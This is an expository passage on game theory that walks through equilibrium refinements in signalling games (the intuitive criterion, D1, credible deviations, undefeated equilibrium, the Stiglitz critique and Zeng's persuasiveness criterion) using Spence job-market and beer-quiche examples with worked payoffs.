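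But the risk of refusal matters more to a negligent defendant. An innocent defendant would offer 3 if the chance of refusal was below two in three, a negligent one only if it was below one in four. Under D1, the plaintiff must therefore conclude that the defendant is innocent and accept, so the equilibrium fails. Under divinity, the plaintiff may keep the prior belief about negligence. The plaintiff does better by refusing if the chance of negligence is above 60 per cent, so the equilibrium also fails this test if half of all defendants are negligent, but passes if 70 per cent are.

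Cho and Kreps showed that D1 selects the Riley outcome in Spence's job market for any number of types. Suppose two types share a level of education, and a worker gets slightly more education than that. The higher type needs a smaller raise to make up for the extra education, so D1 requires the firm to believe the worker is at least as able as that type. The wage then jumps, while the extra education costs almost nothing. In the three-type example, education of 0.01 is enough to break the pool. The Riley outcome gives the three types payoffs of 1, 1.5 and 2, so no worker is better off than in the equilibrium that D1 rejected, and the least able lose 0.5.

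Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, extended the result beyond the job market. They assume that all types rank the receiver's responses in the same way, that the receiver responds better to higher types, and that single crossing holds. D1 then leaves a single outcome, which is the Riley outcome whenever a separating equilibrium exists. Otherwise the highest types may pool on the highest available message, since none of them can separate by sending a higher one. In the two-type market with p = 0.1, if no school offered more education than 0.5, all workers could choose 0.5 and earn 1.9, and D1 would not rule this outcome out.

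### A second justification, from mistakes

These tests rest on strategic stability as well as on imagined speeches. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) had proposed this condition, which roughly requires that, for every pattern of rare mistakes by the players, the game with those mistakes has an equilibrium whose outcome is close to the original.

Suppose the beer-quiche game has 10,000 senders, of whom 1,000 are wimps and the rest are surly, and one order in a thousand is a mistake. If everyone means to order quiche, nine surly senders and one wimp order beer by mistake. The receiver then has good reason not to fight beer drinkers, so all the surly senders want to order beer and the equilibrium breaks down. It could survive only if wimps made this mistake at least nine times as often as surly senders.

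If everyone intends to order beer, nine surly senders and one wimp get quiche by mistake. The receiver would do worse by duelling with this group, so some wimps start ordering quiche on purpose. Once eight wimps have switched, the quiche eaters are nine surly senders and nine wimps, and the receiver is willing to duel half the time. A wimp then gets a payoff of 2 from either breakfast, so no more wimps have a reason to switch. Nearly everyone still has beer, so these mistakes don't overturn the outcome.

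Kreps and Sobel report that, apart from exceptional payoffs, an equilibrium that fails the intuitive criterion is not strategically stable in games with finitely many types, messages and actions. With the same exception, Cho and Sobel prove that D1 and stability select the same outcomes if all types rank the receiver's responses in the same order. Since nearly all of these games have a stable outcome, the tests seldom rule out every equilibrium. *Fully Self-Justifiable Outcomes* (Dilmé, 2025) extends the logic of these tests to all finite games in which players move in sequence, including signalling games with several senders or receivers.

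### Deviations that pay under every belief

D1 strongly restricts the receiver's beliefs, because it rules out a type completely if another type would gain under more responses. Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, see little intuitive reason for this. In their own test, an unexpected message identifies a set of senders, but the receiver may hold any belief about which of them sent it.

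In one example, an employee who may have a talent for numbers decides whether to get an MBA. If the employee gets one, the employer can make them head of human resources or chief financial officer, or give them a raise without a promotion.

| Employee's payoff | No MBA | MBA, human resources | MBA, finance | MBA, raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Not quantitative | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

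The two types are equally likely. The employer gets 5 from the right promotion, 0 from the wrong one and 3 from the raise, so it promotes only when it is at least 60 per cent sure of the type. In one equilibrium nobody gets an MBA, because the employer would assume that an MBA holder is the non-quantitative type and offer the promotion to human resources.

This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion, since both types would gain from the raise. It also passes D1, because only the quantitative type would deviate for the finance job, while a 60 per cent chance of the raise and a 40 per cent chance of human resources would attract only the other type. Eső and Schummer report that the equilibrium is even strategically stable.

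They nevertheless consider the equilibrium vulnerable. Suppose the employer reads the MBA as a claim to be quantitative and believes it. The quantitative type then gains by getting the MBA, with a payoff of 5, while the other type would get 0 and so doesn't get one. A claim to be non-quantitative would lead to a job in human resources, and neither type wants to make it. A claim to be one type or the other would leave the employer free to believe anything, so neither type could be sure of gaining. Only the first reading fits the incentives of the people who would get the MBA.

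Formally, an off-path message m is a credible deviation if exactly one non-empty set C of types satisfies

C = {t : min u(t, m, a) > u\*(t)}, where the minimum is over a in BR(C, m).

In a credible deviation by a set of types C, every type in C gains whatever the receiver believes about C, and every type outside C would fail to gain under at least one such belief. For example, education 0.15 is a credible deviation by the high type in the two-type job market, and education 0.75 is one by workers of ability 2 in the three-type market.

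Grossman and Perry (1986) earlier proposed a test in which the receiver keeps the prior odds among the types in the set. Under that test, the vague claim would also be credible, because an employer who thought the types equally likely would give the raise, and both types would get 3. Eső and Schummer find this inconsistent, since the employer would have to ignore the possibility that only the quantitative type was deviating.

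In their version of the job market and similar games, an equilibrium has a credible deviation exactly when D1 rejects it, so their test selects the Riley outcome without D1's strong restriction on beliefs. It also selects the same kind of separating outcome in a version of Crawford and Sobel's model with costly messages, where D1 can have little effect.

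## What is the Stiglitz critique of reading meaning into unexpected messages?

When one worker in ten has low ability, the intuitive criterion rules out the pooling equilibrium in which no one gets education and everyone earns 1.9. This is because firms should infer that a worker with education 0.15 has high ability, and pay that worker 2. In the paper that proposed the criterion, Cho and Kreps also reported an objection to this argument, which they credited to the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The objection starts from the workers who still have no education.

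### The workers who stay behind

If firms take education 0.15 as proof of high ability, all the high workers will get it. Anyone without education must then be a low worker, and firms should pay that worker 1 instead of 1.9. Low workers had no reason to get education 0.15 while they earned 1.9 in the pool. Now it would leave them with 1.85 instead of 1, so they get it too. But once both types have education 0.15, firms learn nothing from it, and the wage for workers who have it falls to 1.9. Zeng points out that the high workers then have no reason to have gotten it.

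| Who gets education 0.15 | Wage at 0 | Wage at 0.15 | Payoff of low type | Payoff of high type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.9 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| High workers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.925 |
| Everyone | 1 | 1.9 | 1.75 | 1.825 |

All the low workers move to 0.15. Each gains by moving as long as the wage there is above 1.15, and the wage is still 1.9 after the last of them has moved.

The intuitive criterion changes the firm's belief about workers with education 0.15 but keeps its belief that workers without education have a 90 per cent chance of being the high type. These beliefs can't both be right, because high-type workers who have moved to 0.15 no longer have zero education. In general, one can't revise an off-path belief and hold the on-path beliefs fixed. Adjusting all the beliefs until they fit each other and the senders' behaviour leads to a different equilibrium. Zeng concludes that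 choosing an equilibrium means comparing whole equilibria. The same objection applies to D1, which also measures every deviation against the old equilibrium payoffs.

In lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), the critique targets the imagined speech that motivates the intuitive criterion. If players can make such speeches, the game should include the speeches and the inferences others draw from them.

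### One low worker in a thousand

The critique matters most when low types are rare, because high types then lose very little by pooling. Their payoff in the pool, 2 − p, rises smoothly to 2 as low workers disappear. In the Riley outcome, a high worker gets only 1.5 as long as any low workers remain. This jumps to 2 when there are none, because every worker then gets 2 without having to prove anything.

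Suppose one worker in a thousand has low ability. In the Riley outcome, the other 999 each bear an education cost of 0.5, or 499.5 in total. In the pooling outcome, they would each earn 0.001 less than their ability, a total loss of 0.999, and that money would go to the low-ability worker. Separating therefore costs the 999 workers 500 times as much as pooling would.

Kreps and Sobel trace the jump to the condition that low types must not want to imitate high ones. This condition doesn't depend on the share of low types, so it applies in full even if there is only one lemon. They find pooling more reasonable here because, under pooling, the harm that lemons do to owners of good cars shrinks as the number of lemons falls.

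Cho and Sobel concede that the problem is more general. Separating strategies depend only on which types are possible, so the outcome can change dramatically if the modeller adds another type with a tiny probability. Suppose one worker in a million has ability one half, and that education m costs this worker 2m. To keep this worker from imitating them, workers of ability 1 now need education 0.25, and those of ability 2 need 1.25. Their payoffs fall from 1 and 1.5 to 0.75 and 1.375.

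### Beliefs that a joint deviation confirms

Grossman and Perry's test offers a partial remedy. A receiver who sees an off-path message m looks for a set K of types that would want to send it if the receiver believed it came from K. Let a(K) be the receiver's best response to m when it rules out all types outside K and keeps the prior odds among the rest. In Zeng's statement of the test, an equilibrium fails if some off-path message m and some non-empty set K satisfy two conditions:

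- u(t, m, a(K)) ≥ u\*(t) for every type t in K, with a strict gain for at least one of them.
- u(t, m, a(K)) ≤ u\*(t) for every type t outside K.

An equilibrium that passes the test is a perfect sequential equilibrium. The test allows several types to deviate together, and their deviation confirms the receiver's belief about them.

In the job market with p = 0.1, however, every equilibrium fails the test. The pool at zero fails because of education 0.15, with K containing only the high type. The test is stricter than the intuitive criterion, so only the Riley outcome could pass. But suppose a worker chooses education 0.05 and the firm believes that both types would choose it. The firm pays 1.9, which leaves a low worker with 1.85 instead of 1 and a high worker with 1.875 instead of 1.5. Both types gain, so the belief is correct and the Riley outcome fails too.

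More generally, both types prefer a shared education level m to the Riley outcome if 2 − p − m/2 ≥ 1.5, or m ≤ 1 − 2p. (This is the high type's condition; the low type's is weaker.) Some positive m satisfies it whenever p is below one half, so no perfect sequential equilibrium exists in that range. If at least half the workers are low types, the Riley outcome passes the test.

The argument against the Riley outcome is sounder than the argument against the pool. When everyone leaves the Riley outcome for 0.05, nobody stays behind, so there are no other beliefs to correct. When the high workers leave the pool for 0.15, the test assumes that low workers stay because they still get 1.9, but no firm would keep paying them that once the high workers had left. Grossman and Perry make the receiver's belief about the deviators consistent, but not its belief about everyone else, so the Stiglitz critique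 still applies to the argument against the pool.

### Undefeated equilibrium

Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993), argued that the logical foundations of some refinements are problematic, and proposed undefeated equilibrium instead. Kreps and Sobel describe it as a rule for the receiver, who must treat an unexpected message as an attempt by some types to move to another equilibrium that they prefer, whenever that is possible. Equilibrium B defeats equilibrium A if some message m meets these conditions:

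- No type sends m in A, but at least one type sends it in B.
- Every type that sends m in B gets at least as much in B as in A, and at least one of these types gets more.

An equilibrium is undefeated if no other equilibrium defeats it. Under this test, an education level of 0.15 is no longer a reason to reject the equilibrium in which all workers choose zero. Workers choose 0.15 in some equilibria, but the wage for it never exceeds 1.9, so a high worker who chooses it gets at most 1.825 after the cost of education.

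When p = 0.1, the pool at zero education does not defeat the Riley outcome, even though it pays both types more. The only message in that pool is zero education, which low workers also choose in the Riley outcome, so the first condition fails. A pool at education 0.05 does defeat the Riley outcome, because nobody chooses 0.05 in the Riley outcome and both types gain in the pool, with payoffs of 1.85 and 1.875.

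The pool at 0.05 is wasteful, and the pool at zero defeats it in turn, since zero education is then the unexpected message and pays everyone 1.9. Nothing defeats the pool at zero. This result is sensible, but it depends, oddly, on a pool that nobody would propose for its own sake. If schools offered only education 0 or 1, the pool at 0.05 would not exist. Workers in the Riley outcome already use both of those levels, so that outcome would be undefeated even though both types would prefer the pool at zero.

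The share of low types now matters. With p = 0.8, pooling at zero gives workers 1.2, and the Riley outcome defeats it because high workers get 1.5 by choosing education 1. With p below one half, the outcome is pooling, and the high worker's payoff approaches 2 as low types become rare. The low worker's payoff still drops abruptly at one half, from 1.5 to 1. *Reconsidering Spence* (Perri 2014) studies a version of Spence's model in which education also helps put workers in the right jobs, and there too, whether workers pool or signal depends on the share of able workers.

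Streb (2018), in *Credible signals*, adds a similar requirement to the logic of the intuitive criterion. A deviation is credible for a type only if it belongs to another equilibrium in which that type does at least as well. If the deviation is credible for some types but not for others, the receiver rules out the others. Streb thinks the intuitive criterion "goes too far" in the job market when it eliminates pools that no worker wants to leave. He means workers who compare equilibria, since a high worker who expected a wage of 2 at 0.15 would want to leave. An experiment by Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, provides some evidence that people's choices fit undefeated equilibrium better than the intuitive criterion.

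### Types that can only hide together

In the job market, the older tests reject a pool that seems reasonable, but they can also accept one that seems unreasonable, as in an example from Cho and Kreps that Zeng calls the hiding game. The sender is one of two equally likely types, and neither type wants the receiver to identify it. The sender can stay out, which ends the game, or come in, and then the receiver chooses one of three actions. The following payoffs illustrate the structure, and both players get 0 if the sender stays out.

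| Receiver's action after the sender comes in | Sender's payoff, either type | Receiver's payoff, type 1 | Receiver's payoff, type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the sender as type 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Compromise | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Treat the sender as type 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The receiver compromises as long as the chance of each type is between one third and two thirds. In one equilibrium, both types come in and the receiver compromises, giving the sender a payoff of 1 and the receiver a payoff of 2. In another, both types stay out because the receiver would assume that anyone who came in was type 2.

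Everyone is worse off when both types stay out, yet this equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion. Either type would gain from a compromise, so step 1 excludes neither. In step 2 the receiver may hold the worst belief for the sender, which is certainty about the type, and then neither type gains by coming in. D1 doesn't help because neither type is more willing than the other to come in. Eső and Schummer's test doesn't help either, because the receiver would act on a claim to be one particular type, which the sender wants to avoid, and could still be certain of either type after a claim to be one or the other.

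Zeng explains that the intuitive criterion and D1 test whether some type wants to reveal itself through an unexpected message. In the hiding game, each type wants to come in only if the other does too. Grossman and Perry's test covers this case. If the receiver thinks both types would come in and still considers them equally likely, it compromises, and both types gain. The equilibrium in which both come in also defeats the one in which both stay out.

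### What defenders of the older tests can reply

The critique assumes that all the high workers leave the pool. Suppose instead that only one in a hundred of them gets education 0.15. The wage without education then falls to just under 1.9, which low workers still prefer to the 1.85 they would get by following. The high workers who left keep their 1.925. Low workers begin to follow only when the wage without education drops below 1.85, after about 37 per cent of the high workers have left. So if firms do pay 2 for education 0.15, the pool starts to break up, even if those who leave eventually regret it.

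Strategic stability supports the older tests in a similar way, because it considers rare mistakes, and these hardly affect the wage in the pool. Kreps and Sobel accept that players can't take an equilibrium's payoffs for granted if the equilibrium is suspect, but they still regard stability as a theoretical justification for the intuitive criterion. The formal result is for finite games, so when workers can choose any amount of education, the justification applies only "in spirit", as they put it.

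A defender can also reply that once everyone has moved to 0.15, that pool fails the intuitive criterion too, because a high worker could get education 0.3 and be left with 1.85 instead of 1.825. If the low workers follow again, the pool moves to 0.3, and the argument repeats. After six such moves the pool is at 0.9, where low workers get 1. When high workers then move to 1.05, low workers don't follow, because imitating them would leave a low worker with only 0.95. High workers can then cut their education to 1, which produces the Riley outcome. On this view, the critique describes a temporary stage before the Riley outcome. Critics can answer that a high worker who foresaw the final payoff of 1.5 would not give up 1.9 to start the process.

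How far players look ahead also matters in models where firms move first by offering contracts that specify a wage and an amount of education. Suppose all firms pay 1.9 and require no education. A new firm could offer 1.99 for education 0.15, attract only high workers and earn 0.01 on each. The old contracts would then attract only low workers and lose money. Wilson (1977) counted a new contract as a threat only if it would still be profitable after firms had withdrawn the loss-making ones. The pool survives this test because the low workers would turn to the new firm, which would then lose money by paying 1.99 for an average ability of 1.9.

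Riley (1979) let rivals respond by adding contracts instead. Suppose the market is in the Riley outcome and a firm offers 1.8 without requiring education. Every worker would accept, and the firm would earn 0.1 on each. But a rival could then offer 1.94 for education 0.15, which would attract the high workers and leave the first firm paying 1.8 to workers with ability 1. A firm that expects this won't make its offer. Kreps and Sobel report that under standard conditions the separating outcome is the only one that passes Riley's test. So firms' foresight can sustain either outcome, depending on how their rivals can respond.

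Cho and Sobel's defence of D1 is modest. They think that it has a clearer intuition behind it than the full requirements of stability, and that it gives a coherent justification for the separating outcomes that applied economists often use. They also cite work by Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine showing that slightly different versions of a game can have very different refined equilibria. A modeller who isn't sure of the exact game therefore has reason to distrust any refinement of a single version.

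The critique doesn't overturn every conclusion of the intuitive criterion. In the beer-quiche game, if everybody orders quiche and the surly senders then switch to beer, the receiver takes anyone with quiche for a wimp and starts a duel, which leaves a wimp with 1. The wimps therefore switch to beer too, just as the low workers followed the high ones to 0.15. But nine in ten beer drinkers are still surly, so the receiver still doesn't duel, and the surly senders keep the payoff of 3 that they switched for. In the job market, by contrast, the low workers who follow bring down the wage, which removes the high workers' gain from deviating.

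Streb's test also rejects the quiche equilibrium, because ordering beer is credible only for surly senders. Undefeated equilibrium doesn't reject it. Wimps get 2 when everybody orders beer and 3 when everybody orders quiche, so not every type that orders beer prefers the beer equilibrium, which therefore can't defeat the quiche equilibrium. The definition compares only the payoffs in the two equilibria, ignoring that wimps would lose their payoff of 3 as soon as the surly senders stopped ordering quiche.

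## When does a new reading of a message make reluctant types deviate too?

The undefeated equilibrium criterion fails to reject the quiche equilibrium because any type that would order beer in the alternative equilibrium can block the rejection. The wimps' preference for quiche is therefore enough to block it, even though they would switch to beer once the surly senders had. Zeng proposes a criterion called persuasiveness, under which such a preference does not block the rejection in these cases.

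Persuasiveness compares a standing equilibrium with a challenger. Among the types that send a given message in the challenger, some may do better there than in the standing equilibrium and are willing to switch, while others may do worse and are reluctant. When the willing types switch to the new message, the receiver must revise its beliefs about the types still sending the old one, and a reluctant type may then do better by switching too. Its switch changes those beliefs again, which may lead another type to switch. If every reluctant type eventually switches, the challenger is more persuasive than the standing equilibrium.

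### Three abilities

Zeng works through a job market that Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite used in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*. Workers have ability 1, 2 or 3, and these low, middle and high types make up 35, 20 and 45 per cent of the workforce. Education m costs m divided by ability, and firms pay expected ability. The game has many equilibria, including these four:

| | Education (low, middle, high) | Payoff of low type | Payoff of middle type | Payoff of high type |
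|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling at zero | 0, 0, 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Riley outcome | 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Only the high type separates | 0, 0, 3.27 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Middle and high types share a level | 0, 1.69, 1.69 | 1 | 1.85 | 2.13 |

D1 selects the Riley outcome, although every type prefers the pool. The interesting comparison is between the pool and the alternative in the last row.

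In the pool, the wage is 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 = 2.1. In the challenger, firms pay educated workers the average ability of the middle and high types, which is (0.20 × 2 + 0.45 × 3)/0.65, or 2.69. Low workers get 1 without education, so the other workers need at least 1.69 units of education to keep low workers from imitating them. That much education costs a middle worker 0.85 and a high worker 0.56, which leaves them with 1.85 and 2.13.

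The November 2025 version of Zeng's paper gives the shared education level as 1.1. This must be a mistake, because only 1.69 fits the payoffs that the paper reports. At 1.1, the middle and high types would get 2.14 and 2.33 instead, and a low worker could get 1.59 by imitating them.

High workers prefer the challenger by 0.03, while middle workers prefer the pool by 0.25. If the high workers leave the pool for an education level of 1.69, only low and middle workers remain without education, and their average ability is (0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 2)/0.55, or 1.36. A middle worker then gets 1.36 by staying and 1.85 by following, so the middle workers follow. Low workers are left with a wage of 1 and gain nothing by following, because the higher wage of 2.69 minus 1.69 for education is also 1.

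In the Stiglitz critique, low workers followed the high ones, which lowered the wage and removed the high workers' reason for moving. Here the middle workers follow, but the high worker's payoff of 2.13 already allows for their arrival. If they stayed behind and firms knew it, the wage at 1.69 would be 3 and a high worker would get 2.44. A high worker therefore gains by moving whether or not the middle workers follow, so foreseeing that they will follow gives her no reason to stay.

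The high worker's gain is small because the share of low workers is only just large enough to make deviating worthwhile. Let w be the wage in the challenger. The pool includes low workers, so its wage is lower than w by their share times w − 1. In the challenger, a worker of ability k earns w but pays (w − 1)/k for education. The worker therefore prefers the challenger if the share of low workers is above 1/k, which is one third for ability 3 and one half for ability 2. At 35 per cent, only the high type prefers the challenger. At 30 per cent, no type would, so nobody would start the process.

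Education in the challenger costs 0.42 per worker on average, a fifth of output per worker. Low workers lose 1.1 each and middle workers 0.25, while high workers gain 0.03. Persuasiveness does not depend on these losses, because it is a prediction about which equilibrium will prevail, and high workers have no reason to care how their departure affects the others.

### The condition

Let u\*(t) be the payoff of type t in the standing equilibrium and v(t) its payoff in the challenger. Choose a message m that is on-path in the challenger, and divide the types that send it there into two sets:

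- W, the willing types, for which v(t) ≥ u\*(t).
- R, the reluctant types, for which v(t) < u\*(t).

Reading m as it is read in the challenger triggers an unraveling if two conditions hold:

1. At least one type in W strictly gains, so that v(t) > u\*(t).
2. There is a ranking f of the types in R such that, for every t′ in R and every message m′ that t′ sends in the standing equilibrium,

v(t′) ≥ max u(t′, m′, a), where the maximum is over a in BR(μ′, m′).

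The ranking f gives each reluctant type a number, and types with higher numbers leave earlier. The left side of the inequality is what t′ gets by following, and the right side is what it can get by staying with m′. Here u(t′, m′, a) is the payoff to t′ when the receiver responds to m′ with a, and BR(μ′, m′) is the set of the receiver's best responses to m′ under the belief μ′.

That belief leaves out everyone who has already gone. Let U be the set of types that send m′ in the standing equilibrium, except for those in W and those in R with a higher rank than t′. If μ(t|m′) is the receiver's belief in the standing equilibrium, the new belief is

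μ′(t|m′) = μ(t|m′) / Σ μ(t″|m′) for t in U,

and zero for all other types, where the sum runs over every t″ in U. The types that remain keep their relative weights, and the receiver scales them up so that they add to one.

In the job market, m is education 1.69, W contains the high type and R contains the middle type. The message m′ is zero education, and U consists of the low and middle types. Their weights in the pool were 0.35 and 0.20, so the new belief puts 64 per cent on the low type and 36 per cent on the middle type. The wage is 1.36, and since 1.85 ≥ 1.36, the condition holds.

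The sum in this formula is never zero, because U always contains t′. Firms can therefore use Bayes' rule to calculate the value of staying, whereas a test based on off-path beliefs has to specify a belief that Bayes' rule does not determine. If the receiver has several best responses, the maximum uses the one most favourable to t′, which makes the condition harder to meet. A tie between staying and leaving makes it easier to meet, because an indifferent reluctant type counts as leaving.

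If R is empty, the second condition holds automatically, and Zeng calls this a trivial unraveling. The challenger beats the Riley outcome in this way because the middle and high types both do better under the challenger. No type has to be persuaded to deviate, and the high type does not have to deviate first.

### When the middle type stays

The departure of the high workers does not always lower the pool's wage enough to make the middle workers leave too. Suppose 35 per cent of workers are still low, but 60 per cent are middle and only 5 per cent are high. The pool then pays 1.7. If the middle and high workers share an education level of 1.08, just enough to keep the low workers out, they earn a wage of 2.08, which gives the middle workers a payoff of 1.54 and the high workers 1.72.

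A high worker again slightly prefers the challenger. But high workers are few, so zero education still pays 1.63 after they leave. The middle workers would get only 1.54 by following them, so they stay. The challenger's wage of 2.08 was based on middle workers also choosing education 1.08. Firms therefore have no reason to interpret that education level as the challenger requires, and the pool survives this test.

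This equilibrium fails at least one test. In another equilibrium, only the high workers get an education, at level 2.74, for a net payoff of 2.09. Only they send this message, and they gain by it, so the unraveling is trivial.

### The same test in reverse

The shares of low, middle and high workers are again 35, 20 and 45 per cent, but workers now start in the equilibrium with education 1.69. The alternative is the pool, in which all three types send the message of zero education and get 2.1. Low workers currently get 1 and middle workers 1.85, so both are willing to join the pool. High workers are reluctant because they already get 2.13.

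If the middle workers give up their education, anyone who still has 1.69 must be a high worker, so firms pay 3. A high worker who keeps this education gets 2.44, which is more than the 2.1 available in the pool. The high workers therefore do not follow the middle workers, and there is no unraveling. There is only one reluctant type, so no other ranking could change the result.

The two directions differ because the workers who remain lose when higher types leave and gain when lower types leave. Middle workers depend on the high workers to keep up the wage at zero education, so they earn less there once the high workers leave. High workers at 1.69 earn more once the middle workers leave, because pooling with them had lowered the wage.

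Zeng notes that both outcomes are undefeated equilibria. The challenger does not defeat the pool, because middle workers send the challenger's message and would be worse off than in the pool. The pool does not defeat the challenger, because the pool's only message is zero education, which low workers already send in the challenger. Persuasiveness drops both requirements: a type that sends the new message may prefer the old equilibrium, provided it would eventually deviate too, and the new message may already be in use.

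Streb's test also rejects the pool, but its reasoning is weaker. Under the test, the deviation to education 1.69 is credible for high workers, who do better in an equilibrium that includes it, but not for middle workers, who do worse. A firm that therefore ruled out the middle type would pay 3. But at that wage a middle worker would get 2.15 from education 1.69, more than the 2.1 in the pool, and so would deviate too. Persuasiveness avoids this error because its wage of 2.69 already takes middle workers into account.

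### What replaces the certificate

The process resembles the unraveling among silent sellers, where some disclosed only after better ones had. A job market with four ability levels is an even closer parallel. Let abilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 have shares of 30, 10, 50 and 10 per cent, and let the challenger be an equilibrium in which the three higher types choose education 2. They each earn 3 and, after education costs, keep 2, 2.33 and 2.5 respectively.

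| Abilities still at zero education | Wage there | Who now leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.4 | 4, for 2.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.22 | 3, for 2.33 |
| 1, 2 | 1.25 | 2, for 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

But a seller who discloses has proof that buyers must accept, so she can count on a price equal to the product's quality whoever else discloses and whatever buyers expected. Education 2 proves nothing about a worker's ability. A worker who chooses it earns 3 only if firms believe that all three higher types choose it. If firms took the worker for ability 1, they would pay 1, and the unraveling would fail at the first step. Unraveling in the job market therefore depends on firms being willing to adopt a new reading of education 2.

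Disclosure ends with the sellers completely separated, whereas these workers end up in a new pool, where firms still cannot tell abilities 2, 3 and 4 apart. The cost of education keeps workers of ability 1 from joining them.

### Who leaves first

In the four-ability market, the order in which workers leave matters. Once workers of ability 4 have left, a worker of ability 2 would rather stay for 2.22 than leave for 2, but leaves once workers of ability 3 have gone too. A ranking that put ability 2 before ability 3 would therefore fail, though the definition only requires that some ranking works. Requiring only one seems harmless here, because if workers of ability 2 get the first chance to leave and decline it, workers of ability 3 leave anyway, and workers of ability 2 then have reason to reconsider.

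In other games, an early deviation can prevent a later one. Suppose a company has three equally common types of employee, worth 9, 5 and 1 to it, and pays each of them the average, 5. Employees can also apply to a training scheme, which would leave them with 6, 4 and 3.5 respectively if accepted and nothing if rejected. The company rejects anyone it believes to be worth 1. In one equilibrium nobody applies, because the company would believe any applicant to be the worst type and reject them. In another everybody applies and is accepted, because the company would pay anyone who didn't apply only 1.

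Suppose we use the second equilibrium to challenge the first. The best employees are willing to apply, and once they have, the others are worth 3 on average. If those worth 5 apply next, they get 4 instead of 3, and those worth 1 then follow because staying would pay them 1. If those worth 1 apply before those worth 5, they get 3.5 instead of 3, but their departure raises the pay of those who remain to 5, so the employees worth 5 stay.

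Zeng's condition counts this as an unraveling because one of the two orders works. The unraveling also works if both groups leave together, which the definition allows by giving them the same rank. One can defend this verdict by arguing that the other order does not lead to a stable outcome. An employee worth 1 who sees the old job paying 5 will want to come back, which lowers the pay to 3 again. However, the definition does not specify who moves when. Satisfying it shows that a sequence of departures exists, but determining whether people would follow that sequence requires a further theory of how they adjust.

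The first step can also be a problem. Condition 1 uses the payoff that willing types get once all the deviating types have joined. This makes no difference in the three-ability market, where a high worker would do even better deviating alone. In the hiding game, each type gets 1 if both deviate but loses 1 if it deviates alone and the receiver identifies it. Both types are willing, so the unraveling is trivial by definition, yet neither would want to deviate first. Persuasiveness in that game therefore describes types deviating together rather than one after another.

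### Which challenger does the firm have in mind?

A firm that sees education 1.69 has to connect it with the right equilibrium. It could mistakenly connect it with one in which only middle workers choose 1.69, high workers choose 3.69, and the payoffs to low, middle and high workers are 1, 1.15 and 1.77. The firm would then pay 2, and a high worker who had left the pool for 1.69 would get 1.44. But no type would give up a payoff of 2.1 for this equilibrium, so it fails condition 1, and a firm that asks why anyone would have moved can discard it.

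Several other equilibria could beat the pooling equilibrium, but this matters little. The middle and high types can share any education level from 1.69 to just under 1.78 and leave the high type with a payoff above 2.1. Each level belongs to a different equilibrium, so the firm can infer from the worker's choice which one the worker means.

However, the high worker's gain is so small that it depends on the firm almost certainly adopting the new reading. Suppose a worker meets one employer at random, and some employers instead read education 1.69 as a sign of low ability and pay 1. A high worker then gains on average only if more than 98 per cent of employers adopt the new reading. If the others treat the education as uninformative and pay 2.1, the threshold is still 95 per cent. Competition between employers would help, because the worker could take the best offer. But Zeng's definition compares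 payoffs as if the new reading were certain, so it treats a gain of 0.03 the same as a gain of 3.

Some of the types who are supposed to deviate together may do better with a different deviation. *The epistemic spirit of divinity* (2022) develops a solution in which the receiver, when explaining a deviation, takes into account that some types might have preferred a different one. In the four-ability market, for example, workers of ability 4 get 2.5 if they choose education 2 along with workers of abilities 2 and 3. In another equilibrium, they alone choose education 5.33, earn 4 and keep 2.67, while everyone else chooses zero education and gets 2.22.

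If workers of ability 4 have this alternative in mind, a firm should not expect them at education 2. Without them, the wage there would be 2.83, and a worker of ability 3 would get 2.17, slightly less than from staying at zero. The sequence in the table would then stop after its first step. Each comparison between the pool and a challenger leaves such alternatives out.

Persuasiveness deals with them through further comparisons. The equilibrium with education 5.33 is more persuasive than the one with education 2, because workers of ability 4 gain and nobody else sends the message. In the reverse comparison, workers of ability 4 would stay at 5.33 and keep their payoff of 2.67. So an equilibrium that is more persuasive than the pool may be less persuasive than another, and we need the results of all these comparisons before concluding anything about what workers will do.

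### Can a familiar message acquire a new meaning?

Every unraveling changes how receivers read the message that the deviating types abandon. Persuasiveness also lets those types move to a message that is already in use, which is the more radical step. In the second game that Sobel and colleagues construct, by contrast, the sender can leave the equilibrium only for an unused message, so if some workers already had zero education, nobody could give that choice a new meaning.

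A similar restriction left the Riley outcome undefeated when schools offered only education 0 or 1. Persuasiveness avoids this problem. If one worker in ten has low ability and firms interpret zero education as they would in the pool, they pay 1.9 and both types gain, so the pool is more persuasive than the Riley outcome.

It is less clear why firms would adopt that reading. Firms have reason to look for an explanation when a message is new, but workers without education are familiar to them. In an established Riley outcome, every such worker they have hired had ability 1, so one more gives them no sign that anything has changed. An able worker who skips school alone therefore gets 1 instead of 1.5. The wage without education reaches 1.5 only when as many able workers as low-ability workers skip school, which takes one able worker in nine. Beyond that point, the remaining able workers gain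 by skipping school too, but the first to skip it lose.

In Zeng's justification, firms can adopt the new reading before anyone has sent a message. Because the worker moves first, firms can expect high-ability workers to follow whichever equilibrium pays them more, and can interpret every message accordingly. This is reasonable when people are about to play the game for the first time. It has less force when firms have long experience with one equilibrium, because their records support the old reading and would change only after many high-ability workers gave up their schooling.

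## Which equilibrium does unraveling select in job-market signalling, and when does it select none?

Persuasiveness is a comparison between two equilibria, and a job market has infinitely many. But Zeng proves that in Spence's model and others like it, one equilibrium outcome is more persuasive than all the others. It is the one that gives the most able workers the highest payoff.

### Monotone signalling games

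The result covers monotone signalling games. These have finitely many types, a continuous range of messages and the following properties:

- Every type wants the receiver to take a higher action.
- The receiver takes a higher action when it thinks better of the sender.
- Single crossing holds.
- Some message is so costly that no type would send it to pass for the highest type, if the alternative was to send the cheapest message and pass for the lowest.

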